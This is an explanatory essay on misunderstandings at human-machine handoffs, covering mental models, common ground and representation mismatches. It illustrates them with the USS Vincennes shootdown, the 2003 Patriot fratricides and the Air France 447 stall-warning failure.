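# Misunderstanding at Human-AI Handoffs: Differing Representations and Mental Models

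## What a handoff is, and what each side must understand

A handoff is the moment when a person passes control, a question, an assessment or unfinished work to a machine, or a machine passes one of these to a person. Control passes to the driver when a car's lane-keeping system switches off on a wet road and the driver has to steer. Someone who asks a phone for the quickest way home hands it a question. A bank's software hands over an assessment when it flags a card payment as suspicious and a clerk must decide whether to block the card. A person who asks an AI assistant to complete a half-written report hands over unfinished work, and takes it back later to check. The operator is the person who supervises, advises or takes over from the machine, whether a naval officer, a driver or someone typing at home.

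Some handoffs fail even though both sides do their part, because the receiver interprets the message differently from how the sender meant it. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop* (Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, 2019) gives a simple example. A user told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to play a good song, and Siri replied that it could not find "A Good Song" in the user's music. The user wanted Siri to choose a song, but it searched for one with that title. This failure was obvious immediately and did no harm. In a cockpit, the same kind of failure can go unnoticed for minutes while each side acts on its own interpretation.

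### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system or situation behaves, used to predict what it will do next. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that thinking involves "small-scale models" of reality, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the theory in the early 1980s, according to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022). Such models leave out a great deal, and some work even though they are wrong. The review cites the design researcher Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. Such a habit is harmless until the machine does something the model does not cover, and the person may then act confidently on a false prediction.

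In the early 1990s Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea of mental models to teams to explain how expert crews coordinate almost without speaking. They proposed that members of effective teams have shared mental models, meaning that they understand the task and each other in ways compatible enough to predict what their teammates will do. These models cover the equipment, the task, their teammates, and the way the team divides its work and communicates. According to Lim and Klein (2006), shared models should matter most in urgent or novel work, when members must rely on what they already know to predict one another. A sudden handoff of control fits that description well.

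Solid evidence from human teams links similar mental models to modestly better performance. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies and found a correlation of 0.33 between model similarity and team performance, after correcting for unreliable measurement (19 correlations, 1,363 groups). Similarity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in performance. The correlation with team process, meaning activities such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up, was 0.22, and it depended heavily on how researchers measured the models. It was 0.31 in three studies that mapped the links between concepts, and 0.05 in studies that recorded no such structure. This suggests that two people can give the same answers on a questionnaire and still organize the task differently. These correlations don't establish what causes what, since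 teams that communicate well also build better shared models.

There was much less evidence for teams of people and machines. When *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* appeared in 2022, no study had linked a measured shared model to better performance in such a team, and none had measured the models of both the human and the AI members. One obstacle was that researchers could not interview an AI system. Language models now readily answer questions about their own work, but it is harder to tell whether an answer is faithful, meaning that it describes what the system actually represented or did.

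Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, who studied air combat and military command, set out these three levels in 1988 as perception, comprehension and projection. A driver perceives brake lights, comprehends that the traffic is stopping, and projects that there are three seconds left to brake. Situation awareness is momentary and comes from applying a mental model, which lasts for years and changes slowly, to what the person can see. The theory predicts that people with more situation awareness will perform better. The US National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which it did predict performance. Situation awareness is also easier to measure than a mental model, because researchers can halt a simulation partway and quiz the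 operator about the state of the world.

People working together don't all need to know the same things. The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness, in which each member knows what their own job requires them to know, from shared situation awareness, which covers only the knowledge that their jobs both require. An air planner and an army planner need to agree about a storm, but the air planner also needs to know how it will affect flight paths, and the army planner how it will affect supply trucks.

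Sometimes the two sides must be correct as well as agree. People passing in a corridor can use any rule as long as both follow it, but a crew can agree about an aircraft's flight characteristics and still be wrong. Much of a machine's behavior is fixed in the same way, and *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that the operator has one correct set of expectations to learn about that behavior.

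### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties to an exchange know and know they share. The idea comes from economics and philosophy. In 1960 Thomas Schelling analyzed games in which two people win only if they make the same choice without talking. David Lewis used those games in 1969 to explain conventions, which are arbitrary links between signals and meanings. English speakers could have used "chien" instead of "dog", for example. Robert Stalnaker brought common ground into the study of conversation in 1978.

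Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, an encyclopedia article by the psychologist who did most to develop the idea, uses the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. It is not enough that each expects to be there. Each must also take it that they both expect this, and that they both realize it. One formal definition captures this by referring to itself. A proposition p is common ground for a group if and only if

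(x) each member has the information that p and that x.

Written out in full, this becomes an endless list: each knows p, each knows that each knows p, and so on. The first four lines alone give two people 30 propositions to verify, so nobody can be checking them one by one. More plausibly, people rely on a shared basis, such as the spoken agreement that Ken and Maggy both took part in. In conversation, they keep giving each other evidence of whether they have understood, such as a "yeah", a nod or a puzzled question, until they have understood each other well enough for current purposes. Clark calls this grounding. Many machine messages don't allow for it. For example, a car's instruction to turn left in 100 yards sounds the same whether or not the driver knows which left turn to take.

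Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea of common ground from conversation to teams. They stress that common ground does not mean identical knowledge, and that differences of viewpoint can even help, because people have to reconcile them. They also predict how common ground breaks down. One person believes that another knows something. The other does not know it or realize that it matters, so does not ask, and the first person takes the silence as confirmation.

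Their example is a handoff between people, on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and changed the route, and the captain and the first air traffic control center agreed. The next center, which had the new route but not the reason for it, put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming that the controllers there knew about the storms. On the original route, the aircraft had to circle south of the weather until fuel ran low and the crew flew through the front to land.

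Critics have questioned common ground as a research tool. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron had difficulty applying Clark's theory to a recording of abdominal surgery. The National Academies note this criticism and point to shared situation awareness as the concept with well-developed measures.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems should be called teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word misleads users about what they are getting, and he prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) defends the word, arguing that people and AI systems can depend on each other's work as team members do without being equals. A handoff can go wrong on either view, because people also misunderstand tools.

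### One situation, two representations

A representation is the form in which a person or machine holds information about a situation, such as words, categories, map coordinates, or a list of numbers inside a neural network. In aviation, people and machines use different representations. Whitlow and Hickman (2017), in *The Importance of Shared Awareness for Human-Machine Symbiosis*, a presentation from the avionics maker Honeywell, observe that crews and air traffic controllers think in clearances, which someone must then translate into the mode logic of the avionics. The slides give no data on this.

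Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to fly direct to a named place and descend. The controller and the pilot understand the clearance as a permission that fits into a plan for the surrounding traffic. The avionics store the place as a pair of coordinates, without the controller's reason for sending the aircraft there, and the descent as a target altitude and a mode. A mode is a machine state that determines what an input does or what a signal means. If the number on a dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate in another, a pilot who dials the right number in the wrong mode gets a different descent from the one intended. The crew therefore has to translate when entering the instruction and again when reading the display to find out what the aircraft is doing.

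Two representations, such as a street map and a list of coordinates, can differ and both be accurate. Problems arise when a translation between them drops or alters something the receiver needs. The National Academies expect this to happen often with AI, because people and AI systems take in different inputs and will probably interpret them through different models. Machines that learn can widen the gap, as when AI players of the card game Hanabi settle on signals that people can't read.

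### Four mismatches

*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) describes a small air-defense scenario that shows several kinds of mismatch at once. An operator and a software agent watch the same airspace. The agent may send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one by sight, but the operator can overrule it. The agent assigns a friendly aircraft, hawk1, to identify track 313, which may be hostile. The operator wants hawk1 to fly a combat air patrol instead.

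The operator and the agent may use the same word to refer to different things. If the operator says "the threats on the left", meaning the left of the screen, and the agent's software interprets "left" relative to hawk1's position, they will identify different aircraft. This also happens between people. Klein and colleagues describe a speaker who asked an assistant to send his "presentation" to a colleague. He meant the slides and the exercise handouts, but she sent only the slide file.

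The operator and the agent can also agree on the facts about an aircraft but interpret the same signal by different rules. Track 313 is not pointed at friendly forces. Under new tactics, the operator ignores aircraft on such a heading. The agent still follows the older doctrine, which calls for identification whenever an intercept is possible. They would disagree even if the display were perfect.

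The operator and the agent may also divide the world into different categories. Suppose the operator sets a rule for "fast-moving threats", a loose category that an experienced person recognizes on sight. The agent lacks this category, and its closest substitute might be a speed threshold in knots. The two would then agree about most aircraft, which makes the mismatch hard to notice, but disagree about borderline cases.

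Finally, one side may have knowledge with no counterpart on the other. The operator knows that friendly forces have already targeted track 313 and expects them to deal with it. The agent receives only the patrol order, from which it could wrongly infer that the aircraft is not hostile. The operator can tell the agent about the targeting if the agent's data has a place for "already targeted"; otherwise a designer must add one first. The machine can also have knowledge that people lack, and researchers have searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that were new to grandmasters.

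In all four versions an observer sees an operator overrule a machine, but the remedies have little in common. For example, agreeing on the meaning of "left" will not update the doctrine. Wray and colleagues judge that the most pressing problems lie in what the two sides bring to the task and in how differently they perceive it. They base this ranking on their experience of building military systems and on expert opinion, not on experiments.

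### Rival explanations

A failed handoff does not prove a misunderstanding. The National Academies committee judged that people and AI together will outperform either alone only if the people can predict the system's behavior, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and exert control in time. Failing at any of these can lead to the same accident, and so can an error by the system.

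| Explanation | What goes wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The operator takes in the signal and gives it the wrong meaning | The operator can repeat what the machine showed but explains it wrongly; a clearer display cuts errors with no extra time or information |
| Inattention after long monitoring | The signal never registers | The operator cannot say what the display showed; lapses grow with hours on watch |
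| Too little time | The operator reads the signal correctly but acts too late | The right response begins and runs out of time; earlier warning on the same display fixes it |
| Misplaced trust | The operator understands the output and accepts it unchecked | The operator had time and contrary evidence, and did not use them |
| Machine error | The output is false, however well the operator reads it | Logs show a bad sensor, calculation or classification |

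Klein and colleagues use four successive steps from Clark to help distinguish these cases. The receiver of a message must attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it, and act on it. Inattention is a failure at one of the first two steps, and misunderstanding is a failure at the third. Halting a simulation to question the operator can show which step failed. But researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, people report their own reasoning imperfectly, and a question can draw attention to something the operator had overlooked.

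Real misunderstandings often involve more than one failure. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, the crew faced a fuel leak in one wing and suspected a faulty gauge. The captain knew that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and it took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When the crew watched the tape afterwards, the first officer seemed to be at fault. He explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had said no because he could keep it level. The captain had taken his answer to mean that the aircraft was handling normally. The first officer had also been so busy flying that he lost track of the discussion, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. Because "trouble" was ambiguous, his answer hid this gap in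 understanding from the crew.

Investigators cannot pause a real accident to ask the operators what they understand, but they can use recordings, logs and survivors' accounts, and they can test other operators on the same display. If alert, trained people with enough time make the same mistake, one person's lapse is a poor explanation. Bad training may still be a good explanation, but it does not always rule out misunderstanding, because a course can teach operators a false model of the machine.

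## USS Vincennes 1988 and Patriot 2003: symbols that meant different things to crew and computer

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward them, but the ship's computer had tracked the aircraft correctly since takeoff and recorded it climbing the whole way. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

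The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers and display consoles. Aegis gives every object it follows a track number, which the crew use to refer to the object and to call up its speed, course and altitude. Track numbers such as 4474 and 4131 are arbitrary, so they work only as long as everyone uses each number for the same aircraft.

### How the airliner's number changed

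At 06:47 GMT the ship's radar picked up the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles away, and Aegis gave it track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, detected the same aircraft a minute later and reported it as 4131 over Link 11, a radio link that warships' computers use to exchange tracks. The computer on the Vincennes matched the two tracks, kept Sides's number and sent a message over the link that it was dropping 4474. Merging the tracks was correct, because two symbols for one airliner could have looked like two aircraft.

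At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used track number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School study, describes the aircraft as an A-6 Intruder, a US Navy attack jet, flying low and descending.

| Time (GMT) | Aircraft numbered 4474 | Aircraft numbered 4131 |
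|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Iran Air 655 | None |
| 06:48 | None | Iran Air 655 |
| 06:51 | US Navy jet | Iran Air 655 |
| By about 06:53:45 | None | Iran Air 655 |

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, then asked for an update on 4474, according to the Navy historian Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*. He was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 380 knots. Rogers was asking about the aircraft coming toward his ship, but the computer held data for whichever aircraft had the number at that moment. Nothing in the wording of the question or the answer could have revealed the difference.

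Rogers could not easily check the answer. The large screens in front of him displayed each track's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. Someone had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a small panel of text on a console. Rogers usually left those panels to his operators, who he thought were better trained to read them, and his own screen was showing a gun battle with Iranian boats. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship and about seven minutes after the radar first detected it.

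### How much the number mattered

Fogarty's report lists each change of track number but does not treat the changes as a cause of the outcome. Fogarty concluded that a "track crossover problem did not occur", because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. He was right about 4131, but his reasoning leaves out the other track number, which referred to the airliner at 06:47 and to a Navy jet four minutes later.

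Drawing on advice from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty suggested that stress had led the crew to distort what they saw. This was called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new evidence to fit. Fogarty applied it mainly to the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. He also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the shrinking distance and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Someone who hears "eleven, ten, nine" without a unit could understand either miles or thousands of feet.

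Two researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School gave the track number more weight. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) used correlation and regression to compare the altitudes and speeds on the ship's tapes with those that witnesses remembered. The results supported Rogers's argument that there had been a second aircraft and that track numbers had been confused, and Dotterway judged stress less important than Fogarty had. Roberts, who supervised the thesis, reports that Fogarty's team had been briefed on the number swap. She also quotes the medical team's report, as Rogers published it, which calls it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misperceive their displays in the same way.

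The remembered speed is the best evidence for the swap. In its report after the shootdown, the Vincennes described a target at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. The tapes show the airliner flying at 380 to 385 knots in its last minute, but the jet numbered 4474 was flying at 448 knots when one operator called up that number for five seconds at 06:52. The remembered altitude is weaker evidence, because the airliner fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit, and Fogarty traced one operator's memory to that moment.

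The timing suggests that the swap doesn't fully explain the false reports of a descent. Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, no later than about 06:53:45. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about then, and that the false reports began just afterwards. Whoever made them was probably not reading the jet's data. However, some operators remembered seeing a descent earlier, when the airliner was 20 to 25 miles away and the jet still had the number 4474. A glance at the wrong track could have started a belief that others then repeated.

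The swapped-number explanation is also uncertain because nobody can establish when Rogers asked about 4474 or whether the answer reached him before he decided to fire. Fogarty's timeline does not include the question, and the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that cleared his crew, and Dotterway relied partly on interviews with him. A later article from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, calls the swapped numbers only "one possible explanation" for the confusion over the flight path.

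The swap may have made the crew believe the aircraft was descending, but the senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about whether that belief was decisive. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Yet Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

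The swap cannot explain why the crew first suspected the airliner, because they were calling it an F-14 by 06:50, before 4474 had its second meaning. At 06:51 the Vincennes told its headquarters that it would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At most, the wrong number hid evidence that might have made Rogers doubt what he already believed.

### Where the F-14 came from

Aircraft transponders answer a coded radio query with a code of their own. The airliner's transponder replied throughout with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on the large display.

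Fogarty reconstructed the mistake from the record of button presses. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection symbol moved across the screen with the aircraft, but the equipment that queried transponders accepted replies only from a fixed distance, called a range gate, until someone moved the gate by hand. The gate therefore stayed near Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, while the airliner flew away. Unusual air layers were carrying radio signals much farther than normal that day, and a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield probably answered the query.

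If Fogarty is right, the equipment displayed a real reply from the place where its gate was set, and the sailor mistook it for one from the aircraft he had selected. This is a clearer case of misunderstanding than the track number, with better evidence. The ship's main computer, which ties each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

Even so, Crowe did not think the false reply was critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. Local orders required crews to give this kind of label to every track that began in Iran, regardless of what the aircraft was doing. Crist later directed his command to correct that guidance.

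The crew could also have identified the flight from their list of airline departures, but a sailor who checked the list found no matching flight. Cox attributes this partly to the plane taking off 27 minutes after its scheduled 06:20 departure, partly to a difference in time zones and partly to the darkness of the room. This was an ordinary lookup error that better displays would not have prevented. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

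### The gun battle and the second ship

The Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats since 06:43. One of its two main guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment across the control room. Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Crews in the area also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before.

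Some critics think Rogers brought this pressure on himself. A 1993 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that he chased the gunboats into Iranian waters and that they turned toward his ship only after he had permission to shoot. On this view, the main cause was an aggressive commander, and the crew's confusion followed from a fight he could have avoided.

According to the article, the computer on another ship, Sides, was exchanging tracks with the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, received the same F-14 label but judged track 4131 harmless because it was slow and climbing, it gave off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When Carlson heard that Rogers meant to shoot, he wondered whether the more advanced ship had better information: "He must know something I don't know." He did not pass on his doubts. Klein and colleagues describe this kind of breakdown of common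 ground, in which each party takes the other's silence to mean that nothing is missing.

Comparing the Vincennes with Sides can't separate the effect of the track number from the effect of stress, because the two ships differed in both. Sides had given the airliner the number 4131 itself, so its crew had no earlier number to confuse with it, and Carlson was not directing a gun battle. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the data were clear and that stress caused the error on the Vincennes.

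### What the Navy learned

The crew's mistaken picture of the aircraft persisted after the shootdown. In his first public statements, Crowe said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's report corrected all three points.

Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He still recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder gate follow the selected aircraft. He also asked for better training on the transponder equipment and for exercises with simulated airliners. Crowe wanted the large screens to indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The published recommendations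 include nothing about the reuse of track numbers.

Much of the research that followed was about stress. Five psychologists who had read the official findings testified to Congress that intense stress and complex technology contributed to the shootdown, and Congress funded a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Roberts objects that Fogarty offered stress only as a possible explanation, which others then treated as established. If the number or the gate was at fault, teaching crews to stay calm would not fix it.

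### Patriot: a category and a command

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire its own missiles at them automatically. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that Patriot batteries launched 11 times in 2003 and twice shot down allied aircraft. The article draws on a paper by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system.

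The first aircraft was a British Tornado, whose crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, both died. By this account, Patriot was in automatic mode and fired on incoming threats unless a person overrode it. Much of its software came from Safeguard, an earlier program for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost anything Safeguard's radar detected there would be hostile, and one missed warhead could kill millions, so it made sense to favor shooting. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, but its software still favored shooting.

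How often such a category is wrong depends on what share of the objects in the sky are missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software labels 99% of missiles as threats and also labels 1% of friendly aircraft as threats. If 99 of every 100 objects are missiles, about one threat label in 10,000 is wrong. If only one in 100 is a missile, half of the threat labels are wrong, even though the software's error rates are the same. An operator who trusts the label equally in both cases will kill friendly crews in the second.

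Neither Army leaders nor Patriot operators understood this bias, according to Breaking Defense, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them little reason to question it. The Tornado shootdown can also fairly be called machine error, since the system treated a friendly aircraft as a threat. But the system was following rules designed for different airspace conditions, and operators who knew that would have had a reason to check before letting it fire.

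After the Tornado shootdown, the Army stopped Patriot from firing automatically. It left the fire-control computer in automatic mode to keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby so that they would not carry out the computer's commands. Then a sensor glitch produced a false report of an incoming Scud missile. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. But moving a launcher to "ready" reconnected it to the computer, which was still in automatic mode and immediately sent the command to fire. The missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F-18.

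The false Scud report was a machine error, but it need not have killed anyone, because the Army had meant for a person to decide whether to fire. The launchers responded to "ready" as designed, but the order had two meanings because its effect depended on the computer's mode. In manual mode, it would presumably have done what the director wanted, but in automatic mode it removed the only thing preventing the system from firing on a false alarm.

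Army Major General Michael Vane offered a different explanation for the Patriot shootdowns, asking how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Boredom may well have mattered in the Tornado case, where operators had to notice a mistake and override it. It explains the F-18 case less well, because the director noticed the alarm and responded to it. He seems to have had a false mental model of what his order would do.

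### Hawley's case for more expertise

After 2003 the Army changed and expanded the training of Patriot operators, but Hawley thought it was still not enough. He argues that people need at least as much expertise when a system becomes more automated, contrary to the common belief that they need less. An operator who rarely acts must still know when the machine is likely to be wrong and what each command will do in the machine's current mode. Without that knowledge the operator can only let the machine proceed, so a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Hawley places such systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation reliable enough to work alone.

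His argument rests on long experience with one weapon, and the F-18 shootdown supports it well. A director who knew that "ready" would reconnect the launchers to an automatic computer would not have given that order merely to prepare. The Vincennes case supports it less well. The sailor who misread the transponder could have learned to move the gate by hand, but he would have had to remember to do it during a battle. Under Fogarty's proposal, the gate would have followed the selected aircraft, so he would not have had to move it. The Army could also have changed the Patriot command so that "ready" left the launchers disconnected until someone gave a separate order to fire.

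## Air France 447: what a silent stall warning meant

On 1 June 2009, the speed readings failed on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in control. The aircraft stalled at high altitude and less than five minutes later fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning worked as designed, but the design allowed it to go silent while the aircraft was deeply stalled.

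The fullest account is BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, used flight data and cockpit sound recordings recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Lift then decreases, and the pilot must lower the nose to restore it. The angle of attack differs from pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. If an aircraft is dropping fast, its nose can be only slightly above the horizon while the air strikes its wings at a steep angle from below. The A330's displays showed the pilots their pitch but not their angle of attack.

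### From false speeds to a stall

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 02:10 GMT, at 35,000 feet, the three measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest.

At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls". At the same moment the flight-control computers switched from normal law to alternate law. These modes determine how the computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law they no longer do this, and the pilots get only a stall warning.

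The pilots therefore took over both flying the aircraft and keeping it out of a stall. A loud alarm signaled the first change, but only text among the failure messages and small differences on the flight display signaled the second. In normal law, the flight-control computers provide stall protection even when a pilot is flying by hand. Breaking Defense wrongly attributes this protection to the autopilot, which makes the two changes look like one.

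The pilot flying pulled the stick back, and within ten seconds the pitch reached 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The speed on the left display became valid again after 29 seconds, while the speed on the right display may have been wrong for as long as 61 seconds.

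At 02:10:51 the stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall" followed by a cricket noise, began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned at about 02:11:42, and a few seconds later the warning stopped, after sounding for 54 seconds. By then the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

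### Why the warning stopped

The computer that controls the warning takes the highest valid reading from three angle-of-attack sensors and compares it with a threshold. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, it treats every angle reading as invalid, and the warning cannot sound. The rule exists because the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, and bad readings could set off false alarms. But on Flight 447 the stall itself drove the measured speeds below 60 knots, so the computer turned off the warning when the angle was most extreme.

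The 60-knot limit applied to the angle readings. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, which reproduces an early note by the investigators, gives a separate limit of 30 knots for the speed readings. At a measured 45 knots, the aircraft would therefore have had a valid speed reading but no stall warning.

In alternate law, the warning had four possible cases:

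| Angle of attack above the threshold? | Any measured speed of 60 knots or more? | Warning | True situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Silent | No stall |
| Yes | Yes | Sounds | Stalled or close to it |
| No | No | Silent | No stall, but no working warning |
| Yes | No | Silent | Stalled, with no working warning |

After 02:11:45 the aircraft alternated between the two stalled cases. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speeds rose past 60 knots. This made the angle readings valid again, and the warning returned because they were still far above the threshold. When he raised the nose, the warning stopped. A pilot who thought silence meant the aircraft was not stalled would conclude that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall, when the opposite was true. To recover, he would have had to keep the nose down while the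 warning sounded, until the angle of attack had fallen from about 40 degrees to about 10.

The recordings are consistent with this trap. The warning came back ten times. At about 02:12:17 the pilot flying pushed the nose down, and the warning returned. At least twice after that, he seems to have reacted to the warning by pulling up, and it stopped. But he had also pulled up during the 54 seconds when that did not silence the warning, so he may have had another reason. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning, so the recordings can't show what he thought its silence meant.

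The silence also came too late to have caused the stall. The warning had already sounded correctly for almost a minute, though the crew may not have heard it. BEA judged that by the time the warning became intermittent, it was "doubtless already too late" to recover. The silence may have mattered most to the captain, who arrived seconds before it began. The investigators thought the repeated starts and stops made it harder for him to work out what was happening.

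False speeds had already interrupted the warning once, just after the autopilot disconnected. It sounded twice, at 02:10:10 and 02:10:13, for less than a second each time, although the true angle of attack should have kept it on for longer. The warning's threshold depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. According to the report's technical analysis, falsely low Mach numbers probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle. A later chapter instead attributes the interruption to measured speeds that fell below 60 knots. Either way, a correct warning was so short that it could have seemed like a glitch. The copilot who was not flying asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning.

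### What the pilots may have thought

BEA could not establish whether the pilot flying meant to climb, or what pitch or altitude he was aiming for. It was reasonably certain that a badly adjusted seat was not the cause of the climb. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The investigators also could not tell whether he understood that stall protection had been lost, although his colleague had read out the change to alternate law.

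The Flight Safety Foundation states that the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. BEA offered both explanations only as possibilities, and added that the pilots may not have registered the warning at all, which would be a failure of attention rather than a misunderstanding.

There is good evidence that surprise and overload played a part. The autopilot disconnected at night, in turbulence that the pilot flying had been worrying about. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous, and the copilots were also reading failure messages. BEA cites experiments in which people doing demanding visual work failed to respond to alarms, especially rare ones that conflicted with what they saw.

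Poor training is another explanation. Neither copilot had practiced flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there. Their simulator exercises on stalls took place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. The procedure for a stall warning just after takeoff called for full thrust and a pitch of 12.5 degrees. On Flight 447, the pilot flying used full thrust and a pitch of about 12 degrees near 38,000 feet, where the engines could not sustain the climb. If he was following the takeoff procedure, he understood the warning but had the wrong mental model of how the aircraft would respond.

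The displays did little to correct such a mistake. Several computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Around the time the continuous warning began, an arrow on the speed display showed the aircraft accelerating. Some training material also linked shaking to both stalls and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. Almost a minute into the stall warning, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

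Earlier incidents help distinguish between these explanations. BEA studied 13 cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable speed readings at cruising altitude. None of the crews appeared to have followed the procedure for unreliable speeds, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. In a partly overlapping set of 17 incidents, many crews said the warning had seemed inconsistent with what was happening. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, because their pilots held a roughly steady pitch or descended. Doubting the warning was therefore common and usually harmless. Flight 447 differed in its long climb, which was the part investigators could explain least well.

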